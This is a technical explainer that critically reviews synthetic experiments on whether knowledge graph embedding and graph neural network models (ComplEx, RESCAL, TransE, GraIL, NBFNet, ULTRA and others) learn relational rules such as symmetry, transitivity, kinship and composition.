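CP and the F model fail for a similar reason. In CP, r(a,b) depends on a's subject vector and b's object vector, while r(b,a) depends on b's subject vector and a's object vector. The F model has separate vectors for the pairs (a,b) and (b,a). In both models, fitting the mirror of a test fact does not change the entity or pair vectors that determine the test fact. The F model cannot succeed on any single relation because the test pairs never occur in training, so their vectors stay random.

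On the antisymmetric table, DistMult does worse than random because it gives a fact and its mirror the same score. A test fact therefore gets a high score exactly when its mirror is true, which means the test fact is false. Ranking every false fact above every true one gives an average precision of about 0.31, compared with 0.5 for a random order.

RESCAL can represent both properties, but doing so places more constraints on its parameters. At rank 50, a symmetric relation requires 1,225 pairs of matrix entries to be equal, whereas ComplEx needs only 50 imaginary parts to be zero. A training set with 80% of the cells contains both directions of about 784 of the 1,225 entity pairs. In the 2017 preprint of the study, Trouillon and colleagues note that RESCAL's average precision falls at higher ranks and attribute this to overfitting.

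TransE does well on the symmetric table by setting its relation vector to zero, so that the score is just the distance between the two entities. Every entity is at distance 0 from itself, so the diagonal facts r(a,a) get the highest possible score, even though they are all false when the relation is irreflexive. A test set of 250 facts would include about five of them, and ranking those five at the top would limit average precision to about 0.87. The diagonal visibly mattered only on the symmetric and irreflexive table, where all models did slightly worse and TransE lost the most.

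*Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) found the same side effect on real data. It trained TransE and two of its variants on FB15k and on WN18, a graph of word meanings, after adding the missing mirror facts of symmetric relations. It then tested the models on 10,000 random facts of the form r(a,a) from each graph. The models classified almost all of these facts as true.

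Simple algebra explains much of TransE's trouble with antisymmetry, which Trouillon and his co-authors call unexpected. With Euclidean distance, the squared distance for r(a,b) minus the squared distance for r(b,a) is 4w·(a − b), where w is the relation vector. So r(a,b) scores higher than r(b,a) exactly when w·a is smaller than w·b. The dot products with w put all 50 entities in one ranking, and TransE can only favour one direction of each pair in a way that fits that ranking. In a random antisymmetric table, about a quarter of all trios form a cycle, where a has the relation to b, b to c and c to a, and no ranking fits a cycle. When the antisymmetric table is also transitive, it is itself a ranking, and TransE does almost perfectly.

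This argument is only part of the explanation. The study also trained a version of TransE that sums absolute differences instead, and reported whichever version did better. The algebra does not apply to the second version, which evidently did not do well either.

### What the transitive tables test

Trouillon and his co-authors conclude that factorisation models are naturally suited to transitive patterns, since nearly all of them filled in the transitive tables at very low rank. But CP filled in the tables almost perfectly even though it cannot chain premises, because it gives each entity separate vectors as subject and object. This suggests another explanation for the models' success.

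This is possible because of how the tables are generated. If half of the cells were true at the start, the chance that no third entity links a given pair would be about one in a million, and one pass of the transitivity rule would make almost the whole table true. The starting tables must therefore have been sparse. Closing sparse random facts under transitivity joins many entities into one large cluster whose members all have the relation to each other. Any entity that has the relation to one member of the cluster then has it to everything the members have it to.

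As a result, the true cells form nearly a single rectangle. For half of the table to be true, the rectangle must cover about 71% of the subjects and 71% of the objects, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. In the symmetric and transitive case, the result is typically one group of about 35 entities, all related to one another, with some entities left over. In the antisymmetric and transitive case, the result is exactly a ranking of all 50 entities.

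A much simpler model could fill in all three by learning one number for each entity as a subject and another for each entity as an object, then adding the two. In a ranking, the sum could be the subject's age minus the object's. In a rectangle, each number could be 1 for entities inside and 0 for those outside, so that only true facts reach a sum of 2. The model could estimate these numbers from how often each entity has true facts in its row or column, without combining two premises. The tables have low sign rank because such sums separate true facts from false ones. High scores on them show that the models can find such regularities, but not that they learned transitivity.

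The symmetric and antisymmetric tables are far better tests. Their rows and columns carry almost no information about a missing cell, so a model can beat guessing only by using the mirror fact (the same relation with the two entities swapped).

### Less training data

In a second experiment, the 2019 study reduced the training set in steps from 80% to 10% of the table. The validation set stayed at 10%, and the remaining cells formed the test set. For each model, the study used the rank that performed best in validation. On the symmetric table, the scores of ComplEx, TransE and DistMult fell together. On the antisymmetric table, ComplEx stayed ahead at every training size. Except for RESCAL, the models that had succeeded with 80% of the data did not fall much further behind the logic engine.

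The comparison at 10% is less informative than it looks. At that level, the training set includes the mirror of only one test fact in ten. A perfect reasoner with just the training facts would have an average precision of about 0.62, which is not much better than random guessing. The engine, which also has the validation facts, would score about 0.71. The training set also contains both directions of only about 12 pairs, which is very little evidence that the relation is symmetric. Unlike DistMult, ComplEx needs such evidence, but a difference between the two would be hard to see at this level.

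Every model that had filled in the transitive tables when given 80% of the cells could still do so with 20%. With 10%, RESCAL, ComplEx and TransE still succeeded on the two tables that were also symmetric or antisymmetric, but only RESCAL remained perfect on the purely transitive one. The reason for RESCAL's advantage is unclear. CP can represent a rectangle with a single component, so the advantage does not come from the table's shape alone.

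The preprint reaches a different conclusion because its models were trained on all five relations together, with one shared set of entity vectors. ComplEx was the most robust down to 20% of the data but matched the logic engine only at 80%. At 10%, RESCAL did best for ranks up to 30, and the best models were ten points below the engine. The preprint therefore names RESCAL at low rank as the most robust model. The journal version names ComplEx for symmetry and antisymmetry, and RESCAL for transitivity.

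The five tables are independent, so in joint training the entity vectors have to fit five unrelated sets of facts at once. At rank 30, RESCAL has 900 parameters for each relation and ComplEx has 60, which may be why RESCAL did better. When each relation is trained separately, the entity vectors have to fit only one set. The engine's extra facts explain only a few of the ten points, because the three transitive tables are so easy to complete. Trouillon and his co-authors warn against concluding that a model generally needs 80% of the facts, since relations in real graphs are usually correlated and a model can use one to learn about another.

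### Built-in and learned symmetry

DistMult's success on the symmetric table is not evidence that it learned symmetry, because it gives mirror facts equal scores whatever data it is trained on, and even before training. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) calls a representation, together with its method of prediction, optimal if it automatically ensures that all properties of the relations hold. On a symmetric relation, DistMult meets the symmetry requirement of this definition before any training, so a model can satisfy a property without having learned it.

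ComplEx gives mirror facts similar scores after training on the symmetric table and opposite scores after training on the antisymmetric one. The scoring function and training procedure are identical, so the difference must come from the data. Each pair's value is random, so the model's correct predictions must depend on the mirror facts, which meets the standard for induction.

Much of ComplEx's success here still comes from its scoring function, because training only has to choose between the real parts of the relation vector, which produce symmetry, and the imaginary parts, which produce antisymmetry. The antisymmetric tables also suit ComplEx unusually well because exactly one direction of each pair is true, which is rare in real relations.

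Manabe, Hayashi and Shimbo (2018), in *Data-dependent Learning of Symmetric/Antisymmetric Relations for Knowledge Base Completion*, tested how well ComplEx makes this choice. They generated three relations over 50 entities: one symmetric, one antisymmetric and one neither. They trained ComplEx with two penalties on the relation vectors. The standard one adds up the sizes of all real and imaginary parts. Their own adds up the products |Re(wₖ)·Im(wₖ)|, so a component costs nothing if either part is zero. This encourages each component to be purely symmetric or purely antisymmetric and leaves it to the data to decide which. The share of test facts that the models classified correctly was:

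| Penalty | Symmetric | Antisymmetric | Neither | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8% | 92.1% | 65.7% | 81.5% |
| Product | 93.5% | 94.4% | 65.3% | 83.3% |

With the product penalty, most imaginary parts of the symmetric relation and most real parts of the antisymmetric one became zero. The scores for the third relation roughly show how well guessing does, presumably because one truth value was more common than the other. If the training set contained the mirrors of 80% of the test facts, and guesses about the rest were right 65% of the time, a model that had fully learned symmetry would score about 93%. The model trained with the product penalty reached that score, and the one trained with the standard penalty scored slightly lower.

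The choice was less clear on real data. In FB15k, relations with more symmetric facts had fewer non-zero imaginary parts under the product penalty, but many remained even for completely symmetric relations. Under the standard penalty, the correlation was weak or absent. Manabe and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to entity pairs for which the relation is false in both directions. The product penalty still raised the MRR on FB15k from 0.695 to 0.733, compared with 0.711 under the standard penalty.

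A model that has to learn symmetry can also fail completely. On "similar to", a symmetric relation in WN18, *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* reports an MRR of 1.000 for both DistMult and ComplEx, 0.244 for TransE and 0.001 for RESCAL. RESCAL's best rank on this graph was 50, so it had 2,500 weights to learn for the relation. TransE's low score is consistent with Rossi and colleagues' finding that models handle the symmetric relations in WordNet benchmarks easily, with TransE as one of two notable exceptions. TransE's zero vector evidently works better when a relation is modeled alone than when it is one of many.

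### Rules that link relations of the same pair

Singh, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2015), in *Towards Combined Matrix and Tensor Factorization for Universal Schema Relation Extraction*, ran a synthetic test in which the F model does have something to learn from. They generated four kinds of relation over 100 entities:

- Black holds between any two entities with probability 0.5.
- Red holds wherever Black does.
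- Green holds between entities of different types.
- Blue holds wherever both Black and Green do.

They made five relations of each kind and hid 10% of the Red, Green and Blue facts. At rank 6, the F model predicted Red well but not Green. RESCAL, CP, TransE and two other models with entity vectors predicted Green but not Red. None of them predicted Blue.

Red resembles the symmetric table, because Black is random and the only useful evidence is the Black fact for the same pair. In the F model, both facts use the same pair vector, so fitting one affects the other. Green resembles the transitive tables, because knowing each entity's types is enough.

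The entity models' failure on Red may be due more to having too few parameters than to the rule itself. They could represent the rule by giving Black and Red the same relation vector, but this would help only if they could fit Black. The five Black relations contain about 50,000 random bits, and at rank 6 each entity model has fewer than 2,000 learned numbers. The F model has six for each of 10,000 pairs. Singh and colleagues argue that the number of parameters matters little, because the pattern stayed the same from rank 1 to rank 10. But even at rank 10, the entity models are far too small to store the Black facts. In the 50-entity experiments, by contrast, the rank went up to the number of entities.

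Singh and his co-authors then combined the two approaches. One hybrid adds the F model's score to a score from entity vectors. Another first passes each score through a function that flattens low values, so that neither part can easily override the other. Both hybrids matched the better of the two original models on Red and Green, and on Blue their average precision was close to 0.9 at rank 5. A Blue prediction requires the Black fact for the pair as well as the types of the two entities, and only the hybrids had parameters for both kinds of information.

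## Kinship rules, and transfer to a family without the target facts

Kinship is a harder test than symmetry, because a rule such as "a father's father is a grandfather" links several relations and several people. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network represented each person with six numbers. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it answered most of the other four correctly. Some of the six numbers came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, and did so in the same way for both trees. People in matching positions therefore had similar numbers, although no fact connected the two families.

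Hiding four facts leaves plenty of other evidence about the people involved. Trouillon and colleagues (2019) also hid whole blocks of facts. In the most extreme case, one family had no training facts for 13 of its 17 relations.

### Five separate families

They generated five families of 23 people. Each family consists of a founding couple, their three children, the children's spouses, three grandchildren from each marriage, and the spouses' parents (2 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 6 = 23). With 17 relations, there are 17 × 23 × 23 = 8,993 possible facts per family, of which about 3% are true. A random ordering would therefore have an average precision of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the single-relation tables.

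Anyone who has the mother, father, son and daughter facts can deduce the other 13 relations, which range from husband and wife to cousin. Three of the rules are:

- father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c)
- daughter(a, c) ∧ son(b, c) ⇒ sister(a, b)
- son(a, b) ∧ daughter(b, c) ∧ son(d, c) ⇒ uncle(d, a)

The sister rule applies when a and b share a parent c. In the uncle rule, b is a's mother and d is b's brother. Variants of these rules cover the other combinations of men and women. The cousin rule has four premises.

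The data contain no facts, true or false, that link people from different families, so the families share only the parameters of the relations.

### Three ways to hide facts

Trouillon and his co-authors divided the facts in three ways, each with an adjustable share p:

| Split | Always in the training set | Added to the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | a share p of all facts |
| Evidence | mother, father, son and daughter facts of all five families | a share p of all other facts |
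| Family | all facts of four families, and the mother, father, son and daughter facts of the fifth | a share p of the fifth family's other facts |

The share was 80%, 40%, 20% or 10%, and on the family split also 0%. A further 10% of the facts in the last column served for validation, and the rest were the test set. The random split is a control. The evidence split tests whether models can use the four main relations to predict the other 13, and the family split tests whether they can apply what they learn from four complete families to a fifth. On both of these splits, a logic engine with the rules gets a perfect score of 1 at every value of p. Researchers had tested rule-based systems on similar splits for years, but had rarely tested latent factor models this way.

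On the random split, ComplEx and RESCAL were almost perfect when trained on 80% of the facts. Trouillon and colleagues conclude that both models can learn genealogical reasoning, but a model could score highly on this split by learning only inversion and symmetry. When grandmother(Alice, Bob) is in the test set, its inverse grandson(Bob, Alice) is in the training set about 80% of the time. Facts about husbands and wives, uncles and nephews, and cousins come in similar pairs.

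The other models did worse. DistMult and TransE again had trouble with antisymmetric relations, and CP's scores dropped quickly as the training set shrank. The F model failed because two people in these families never have more than one relation in the same direction, which left it with no other true fact about a pair to learn from.

With only 10% of the facts, low-rank RESCAL and TransE overtook ComplEx. Trouillon and his co-authors suggest that TransE benefits from a term that measures how similar two people's vectors are and so gives higher scores to pairs from the same family. That cannot be the whole explanation, because every test fact concerns two members of the same family. The term might instead help to separate relatives from in-laws, since only about half of the pairs within a family have any of the 17 relations.

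On the evidence split, scores fell more slowly as p decreased. We would expect this if the models use the four main relations, but the training set is also much larger, with 14,019 facts at 10% compared with 4,496 on the random split. RESCAL was the best model at every p as long as its rank was not too high. At a certain rank, its average precision suddenly dropped, and results around that point were very uneven. Trouillon and colleagues could not explain this. At 20% and 10%, all models were still far below the logic engine.

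One suspected cause was the imbalance between relations. At 10%, the training set has 2,645 facts for each main relation but only about 264 for each of the others, so the people's vectors mostly have to fit the main relations. In the 2017 preprint, Trouillon and colleagues expected weighting the facts to fix this easily. When they tried it for the journal version, average precision fell by about 0.1 on average, and they concluded that correcting the imbalance does not help.

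However, the weights they describe would make the imbalance worse. The weight of a fact is the number of training facts with the same relation, divided by the number for the most common relation. At 10%, this gives a mother fact a weight of 1 and a grandmother fact a weight of 0.1. If their code followed this description, the lower scores are evidence that imbalance does matter.

### The fifth family

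RESCAL was again the best model on the family split. At low ranks, its average precision was at least 0.9 with only 10% of the fifth family's target facts. ComplEx was best at high ranks, but with 10% of those facts its scores were far below RESCAL's best.

Some knowledge must have passed from the complete families to the fifth. In both the evidence split and the family split at 10%, the model trains on all the mother, father, son and daughter facts of a tested person's family and on a tenth of its other facts. The family split also includes every fact about the other four families, and its scores were clearly higher. No fact connects the families, so the improvement must have come through the relation embeddings. The preprint suggests that part of it came from better balance between the relations, but this too could only have reached the fifth family through those embeddings.

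With no target facts from the fifth family in training, all models failed, though RESCAL and TransE did less badly than the others. The 10% setting has only 688 more training facts than the 0% setting, and about 20 of them are true. Each person is the subject of about 30 of these facts and the object of about 30, so together they determine how everyone in the family relates to the 13 target relations. The models failed at 0% even though another 688 of the fifth family's target facts were in the validation set, which was used to choose the regularisation strength and when to stop training.

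### Sisters and grandfathers

Trouillon and colleagues explain the failure in the preprint with a small example of two families, with sisters a and b in one and sisters c and d in the other. The training data contain every sister and grandfather fact about a and b, but only the sister facts about c and d. From the first pair, a model should learn that sisters are not each other's grandfathers and that nobody is their own grandfather.

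Take DistMult with two components, and write ⟨w, x, y⟩ for the score w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂. True facts need a positive score and false ones a negative score. If s is the vector for sister and g the vector for grandfather, the training data require:

- ⟨s, a, b⟩ > 0, ⟨s, a, a⟩ < 0 and ⟨s, b, b⟩ < 0
- ⟨g, a, b⟩ < 0, ⟨g, a, a⟩ < 0 and ⟨g, b, b⟩ < 0
- ⟨s, c, d⟩ > 0, ⟨s, c, c⟩ < 0 and ⟨s, d, d⟩ < 0

Correct predictions for the second pair would also require ⟨g, c, d⟩, ⟨g, c, c⟩ and ⟨g, d, d⟩ to be negative. The preprint notes that the nine training conditions do not guarantee this. For example, let s = (1, −1), g = (−1, 0), a = (1, 2), b = (1, −2), c = (1, 2) and d = (−1, −2). The scores are then:

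| | First pair (a, b) | Second pair (c, d) |
|---|---|---|
| sister, between the two | 5 | 3 |
| sister, each with herself | −3 | −3 |
| grandfather, between the two | −1 | 1 |
| grandfather, each with herself | −1 | −1 |

The model gives every training fact the right sign, but it also predicts that c is the grandfather of d. Adding more families with complete facts would not prevent this, because a hundred more pairs of sisters could have the same vectors as a and b, leaving the vectors of c and d no more constrained than before.

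The example shows that a wrong solution exists, but not that training would choose it. With the two relation vectors fixed at these values, however, the loss does not favour the right solution either. For any lengths of c and d, the sister facts fit best when both first components are zero, as in c = (0, 2) and d = (0, −2). The grandfather score depends only on the first components, so it is 0, which gives a probability of 50%. In general, a relation can depend on a part of the vectors that the known facts about a person do not determine. A few target facts about the person can fix that part, which would explain why 10% made such a difference.

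The four main relations do encourage people with fewer known facts to have embeddings like those of their counterparts in complete families, although Trouillon and colleagues conclude that nothing does. Everyone's embedding has to fit these same relations, and each person appears in about 180 facts that use them. At rank 5, RESCAL has only five numbers per person to fit those facts, so counterparts should have fairly similar embeddings, as they did in Hinton's network. At rank 50, their embeddings can differ much more. The influence of the main relations is consistent with RESCAL's success at low rank with 10% of the target facts, but it was evidently too weak to replace those facts altogether.

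### Which models the argument covers

The DistMult example also applies to three other models. ComplEx gives the same scores if all its imaginary parts are zero, RESCAL if its matrices are diagonal, and CP if each person has the same vector as subject and as object. A wrong solution can therefore fit all the training facts in all four models. Trouillon and colleagues think RESCAL held up better because its relation matrices have more parameters and so carry more information between families.

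That explanation does not work for TransE, which has no more parameters per relation than DistMult. But in TransE, the relation vectors alone can imply the conclusion. If training on the complete families makes the grandmother vector twice the mother vector, and the fifth family's mother facts fit closely, then its grandmother facts must fit fairly closely too, even if none of them were in the training data. The example with the sisters does not rule this out, and trained models have since succeeded at a simpler version of the task, in which the disconnected pieces are triangles instead of families.

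TransE still failed on the families, but it could hardly have succeeded, since it cannot represent all the kinship rules at once without merging mothers with fathers. None of the six models has relation parameters that can represent all the rules, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model with such parameters could transfer them.

Trouillon and his co-authors propose sharing parameters between entities, for example by factorising the matrix of entity vectors, or regularising this matrix as a whole instead of each entity separately. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* uses a related idea. It lists the relations that each entity has as a subject and as an object, and gives all entities with the same list a shared starting embedding, which a neural network then refines. This could bring the embeddings of counterparts together even if no path connects them. Without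 the target facts, however, a grandmother in the fifth family would have a shorter list than her counterparts, because hers would lack the grandmother relation. The method would then depend on matching her to the most similar group.

### Scoring a fact from its surroundings

A more radical solution is to use no entity embeddings. *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning* (Teru, Denis and Hamilton, 2019) introduced GraIL, which scores a possible fact from the known facts around it. To score grandmother(Alice, Bob), GraIL collects the people on short paths between Alice and Bob and labels each person with their distances to Alice and Bob, so Eve gets (1, 1). A graph neural network then gives each person a vector based on these labels and repeatedly updates it using the neighbours' vectors and the relations between them. GraIL computes the score from the resulting vectors and a learned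 vector for grandmother.

GraIL doesn't use names in this calculation, so two pairs of people with identical surroundings in the graph always get the same score, even if they belong to different families. It can score pairs that include a new person without further training if some facts about that person are known, but the relations must have appeared in its training data.

To test this, Teru and colleagues compared GraIL with RuleN, a rule miner, on pairs of graphs from three benchmarks. The two graphs in each pair had no entities in common. The smallest Freebase pair has 1,594 entities in the training graph and 1,093 in the test graph. They trained on the first graph, hid 10% of the facts in the second, and counted how often each method ranked a hidden fact in the top ten when it was mixed with 50 random false ones. Guessing would succeed about 20% of the time.

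*Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (2021) reports higher scores with a different design, NBFNet. For the query grandmother(Alice, ?), NBFNet places a vector for grandmother at Alice and zeros everywhere else. At each step, it passes vectors along the known facts, transforms them according to each fact's relation, and combines the vectors that arrive at each person. After six steps, each person's vector summarises the paths of up to six facts that lead there from Alice, and a small network turns that vector into a score.

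NBFNet uses the transformations of TransE, DistMult or RotatE, but applies them along chains of facts in the graph instead of using them to compare two stored entity vectors. A relation can also have different parameters at each step, which allows the model to distinguish a father's mother from a mother's father.

The share of hidden facts in the top ten, in percent, was:

| Pair of graphs | RuleN | GraIL | NBFNet |
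|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, version 1 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 83.4 |
| FB15k-237, version 2 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 94.9 |
| FB15k-237, version 3 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 95.1 |
| FB15k-237, version 4 | 85.6 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| WN18RR, version 1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 94.8 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 90.5 |
| WN18RR, version 3 | 53.4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| WN18RR, version 4 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 89.0 |

Ordinary embedding models are missing from this comparison because they have no vectors for the new entities. The results are also better than they would be in a real search, because the correct answer is ranked against only 50 others. On another graph, the share of correct answers that a later model placed in its top ten fell from 71.7% to 7.7% when each was ranked against every entity.

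A model without entity embeddings also can't store information about specific entities it saw in training. When Teru and colleagues tested on entities from the training graph, GraIL's average precision on FB15k-237 was 92.1%, compared with 98.5% for TransE. NBFNet largely removed this disadvantage. In the usual test with known entities, its MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.415, compared with 0.338 for RotatE. It had 3 million parameters, while TransE had 30 million.

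These methods could also fail on the fifth family. In the complete families, a grandmother fact almost always comes with its inverse, so a model could learn to rely on the inverse. The fifth family contains no such inverse facts, so this shortcut would fail there. NBFNet's training procedure reduces this risk by removing facts that directly connect the two entities in a query, which encourages the model to use longer paths. All the kinship rules above correspond to paths if the model can also follow facts backwards, which NBFNet allows by adding the inverse of every fact to the graph.

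### New relations as well as new people

GraIL and NBFNet both learn parameters for each named relation, so neither could use a graph with new relations. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit with a model called ULTRA. It first builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations. Two relations are linked if they share an entity, and the link records whether that entity is the subject or the object of each. For instance, mother is linked to itself because Eve is the object of one mother fact and the subject of another. ULTRA computes a vector for each relation from its position in this second graph, then runs a version of NBFNet on the original graph using those vectors.

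The model has only 177,000 parameters. Galkin and colleagues trained it on three graphs, FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-Medium (from Wikidata), and tested it on 54 others. Its mean MRR was 0.366 without further training and 0.408 after brief fine-tuning, compared with 0.393 for the same architecture trained separately on each graph. On the 13 of these graphs whose entities stay the same between training and testing, many of them large, the model without fine-tuning was further behind separate training, at 0.312 compared with 0.384.

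One of the 54 graphs, Metafam, consists of family trees. *A Multi-Task Perspective for Link Prediction with New Relation Types and Nodes* (2023) describes generating trees of up to 26 people, then hiding some of the parent facts in some training trees and some of the child facts in others. The test set has 25 new trees in which the relations have swapped names and only facts about mothers and fathers are missing.

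On Metafam, ULTRA had an MRR of 0.238 before fine-tuning and 0.997 afterwards. The fine-tuned model transferred almost perfectly to families it had never seen, which the latent factor models could not do. But this task is easier than the one with the fifth family, which had no target facts. If a test tree still contains the fact that Bob is Eve's son, a model can infer that Eve is his mother by inverting that relation and using her sex, without combining facts about several generations.

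Judging by the first number, ULTRA did not learn how kinship works from training on three general graphs. *Flock* (2025) attributes this to relations that are structurally similar but require opposite predictions. For example, ULTRA gives "father of" and "son of" almost the same vector. This happens in the second graph because, in a tree with several generations, some fathers are also sons, and some people have both a father and a son. The two relations therefore connect to each other and to the other relations in much the same way, and little distinguishes the older generation from the younger. *Flock* replaces ULTRA's relation vectors with ones computed from random walks through the graph. The randomness separates relations that otherwise look the same, and the model does much better on Metafam without fine-tuning.

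Later work has improved the average scores, though not always for reasons related to rules. Xin, Nayyeri and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Structural Knowledge Graph Foundation Model*, suspected that ULTRA's single transformation, the product used in DistMult, prevented it from handling some kinds of relations. Their model, GAMMA, runs two transformations in parallel, one using complex numbers and the other using split-complex numbers, whose imaginary unit squares to +1 instead of −1. On 18 graphs with new entities but familiar relation types, MRR rose from 0.412 to 0.441 without fine-tuning, and over 53 graphs it rose from 0.360 to 0.376.

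Xin and colleagues also sorted the test facts by the kind of rule that their relations follow:

| Kind of relation | Graphs | ULTRA's MRR | GAMMA's MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 12 | 0.824 | 0.854 |
| Antisymmetric | | 0.316 | 0.324 |
| Composition | 39 | 0.355 | 0.363 |

The gain on compositions is small, and both models remain far better on symmetric relations, where the same fact with its entities swapped is often available. A control experiment also suggests that the algebra explains only part of the overall improvement. When both of GAMMA's parallel transformations used DistMult's product, the overall MRR was 0.372, so three quarters of the improvement over ULTRA came from having two weighted branches and a quarter from the new kinds of number.

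Transfer may not require an elaborate architecture. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026) rewrites the input graph so that every fact becomes a node linked to its subject, object and relation. Relations then become ordinary nodes, and every graph uses the same six types of link. Pradel trained five standard graph neural networks on a single graph of 4,245 facts for 30 minutes each and tested them on 40 graphs with new entities. The best matched ULTRA, which had trained on three much larger graphs. This suggests that much of the ability to transfer comes from how facts are represented and does not require much training data.

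### Whether these models learn sound rules

Transfer to new entities does not by itself show that a model has learned sound rules, meaning rules that yield only true conclusions from true facts. Teru and colleagues prove that for every rule whose premises form a path, some parameter setting makes GraIL give the conclusion a non-zero score exactly when the path exists. One dimension and as many layers as the rule has premises are enough. For several rules with the same conclusion, another setting makes the score proportional to the number of rules that apply. These results show that GraIL can capture rules, in the sense used for embedding models, but not that training finds such settings.

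Teru and his co-authors also infer from GraIL's higher scores that it learns the same path rules as RuleN, as well as more complex patterns. The scores are consistent with this, but GraIL could also achieve them by using patterns that usually hold but have exceptions. For example, if people usually live where their spouse lives, a model that has learned this pattern will rank true facts highly but still be wrong about couples who live apart. Its predictions depend on the surrounding facts, as they would with a rule, but don't necessarily follow from them.

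A conclusion deduced from if-then rules remains valid when we add more true facts. But GraIL averages the vectors of everyone in the surrounding graph, so one more relative on a path between Alice and Bob can change the score of grandmother(Alice, Bob), even if the two original mother facts remain. Training might make such effects small, but the architecture does not prevent them.

The training graphs also strongly affect what ULTRA learns. *Double Equivariance for Inductive Link Prediction* (2023) reports a test in which models had to name the relation between two entities in unfamiliar graphs. When ULTRA had trained on a graph about infrastructure, its first answer was right 77.2% of the time. Adding a graph about locations to the training data reduced this to 48.7%. A rule miner could have kept the useful rules from the infrastructure graph and added others, but ULTRA has to use the same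 small set of parameters for both graphs.

GraIL, NBFNet and ULTRA take the known facts as input for each prediction, which makes it much easier to test whether a prediction depends on its premises. An experimenter can delete mother(Eve, Bob) from the input and, without retraining the model, see whether the score of grandmother(Alice, Bob) falls.

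## Composition in synthetic graphs with noise, and explanations other than rules

A model can rank Bob first for grandmother(Alice, ?) without using the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother. Bob may be one of the few people whose known facts connect him to Alice, or he may appear in many grandmother facts. Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these possibilities in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, mainly using TransE and a graph of thousands of unconnected triangles.

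### Three ways to predict a missing fact

They define three kinds of learning by the information that each may use:

- Motif learning uses small patterns of labelled facts. The pattern for composition is a triangle of entities a, b and c with the facts r₁(a,b), r₂(b,c) and r₃(a,c).
- Network learning uses only the connections between entities and their direction, and ignores which relation each fact belongs to. Such a model might favour Bob because he is two steps from Alice.
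- Unstructured statistical learning uses frequencies. Such a model might answer "English" whenever the question is which language somebody speaks.

Only motif learning resembles rule learning, and only loosely. No fact in a triangle is marked as the conclusion, so a model that has learned the pattern may also infer r₁(a,b) from the other two facts. That inference can be wrong. For example, if Alice is Bob's grandmother and Eve is his mother, Alice need not be Eve's mother.

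An embedding model can do all three at once. To tell them apart, Douglas and his co-authors change the model or the data and measure how far the score falls. Freezing the relation vectors at their random starting values should stop the model from learning that w₁ + w₂ = w₃, while the entity vectors can still learn which entities are close to each other. The researchers warn that freezing can also lower the score for unrelated reasons, such as unsuitable starting values. Giving every fact the same relation name leaves only the information about which entities are connected. Adding random facts in new relations should mainly interfere with the model's use of those connections.

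### The triangle graph

In the basic graph, 7,497 of the 10,000 entities form 2,499 separate triangles, and the other 2,503 have no facts. Douglas and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the triangle facts and tested on the rest, ranking each correct answer against 500 random entities. In further graphs, they added random facts to the training set but never tested on them, since nothing could predict them.

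A model can work out r₃(a,c) only if r₁(a,b) and r₂(b,c) are both in the training set, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Otherwise nothing in the training data connects a to c. Guessing among 501 candidates gives a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of only 0.014, so the highest expected MRR is about 0.64.

The results for TransE, with learned and with frozen relation vectors, were:

| Random facts per triangle fact | MRR, learned | MRR, frozen | Gap, learned | Gap, frozen |
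|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.022 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.727 | 1.78 |
| 27 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.947 | 1.65 |

The gap is the length of w₁ + w₂ − w₃ divided by the average length of a relation vector. For three random vectors of equal length, the gap is typically √3, or about 1.73, and the frozen vectors are near that value. The noisiest graph also differs in its triangles. It has 999 triangles of one kind and 499 of a second kind, which uses three other relations. Four more relations occur only in random facts.

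On the clean graph, training on facts alone reduced the gap to 0.022, so the relation vectors satisfied the composition condition almost exactly. The proofs about TransE's capacity could not establish that training would produce this result. The frozen vectors serve as a control because they show how large the gap is when a model has learned nothing about the relations. Kim and Kim had no such control when they plotted PairRE's relation vectors.

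Yet the frozen model still scored 0.58, even though its relation vectors cannot satisfy the condition. Suppose r₃(a,c) is the test fact and the model fits the other two facts exactly, so that c is at a + w₁ + w₂. The model predicts that the answer is at a + w₃. If the frozen vectors are random and of length 1, c is about 1.73 away from that point. This is a poor fit, but thousands of unrelated entities can be much further away. The only other entities nearby are a, at distance 1, and b, at about 1.41.

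Each of these two has only a 5% chance of being among the 500 random candidates. A model that always ranked both above c would still have an MRR of about 0.61. So on the clean graph, a model can get nearly the best possible score just by finding the right triangle. TransE's relation vectors encode the rule on this graph, but its score of 0.62 isn't evidence that its predictions depend on the rule.

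A stricter test would rank c against only a and b. By the same arithmetic, the frozen model would usually rank c last, and the model with learned vectors would rank it first.

### What noise changes

Random facts make closeness a much worse guide. On the clean graph, b is the only entity other than c within two steps of a. There are about eight others with one random fact per triangle fact, about 36 with three (the third graph), and about 600 on the fourth and noisiest graph. About 5% of them will be among the candidates, so the frozen model has to rank c against roughly two nearby entities on the third graph and 30 on the fourth.

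This explains why learning the relation vectors matters more as noise increases. Learning them adds 0.04 to the MRR on the clean graph, 0.09 on the second and 0.23 on the third, where it nearly doubles the score. The third comparison is the experiment's best evidence that TransE's predictions depend on what it learned about the relations.

However, freezing the relation vectors also makes the entity vectors worse. About half of the triangles have all three facts in the training set, and a model whose frozen vectors do not add up cannot fit all three. A cleaner control would freeze the relation vectors at random values that satisfy w₁ + w₂ = w₃. If the score then recovered, the composition condition would be the reason.

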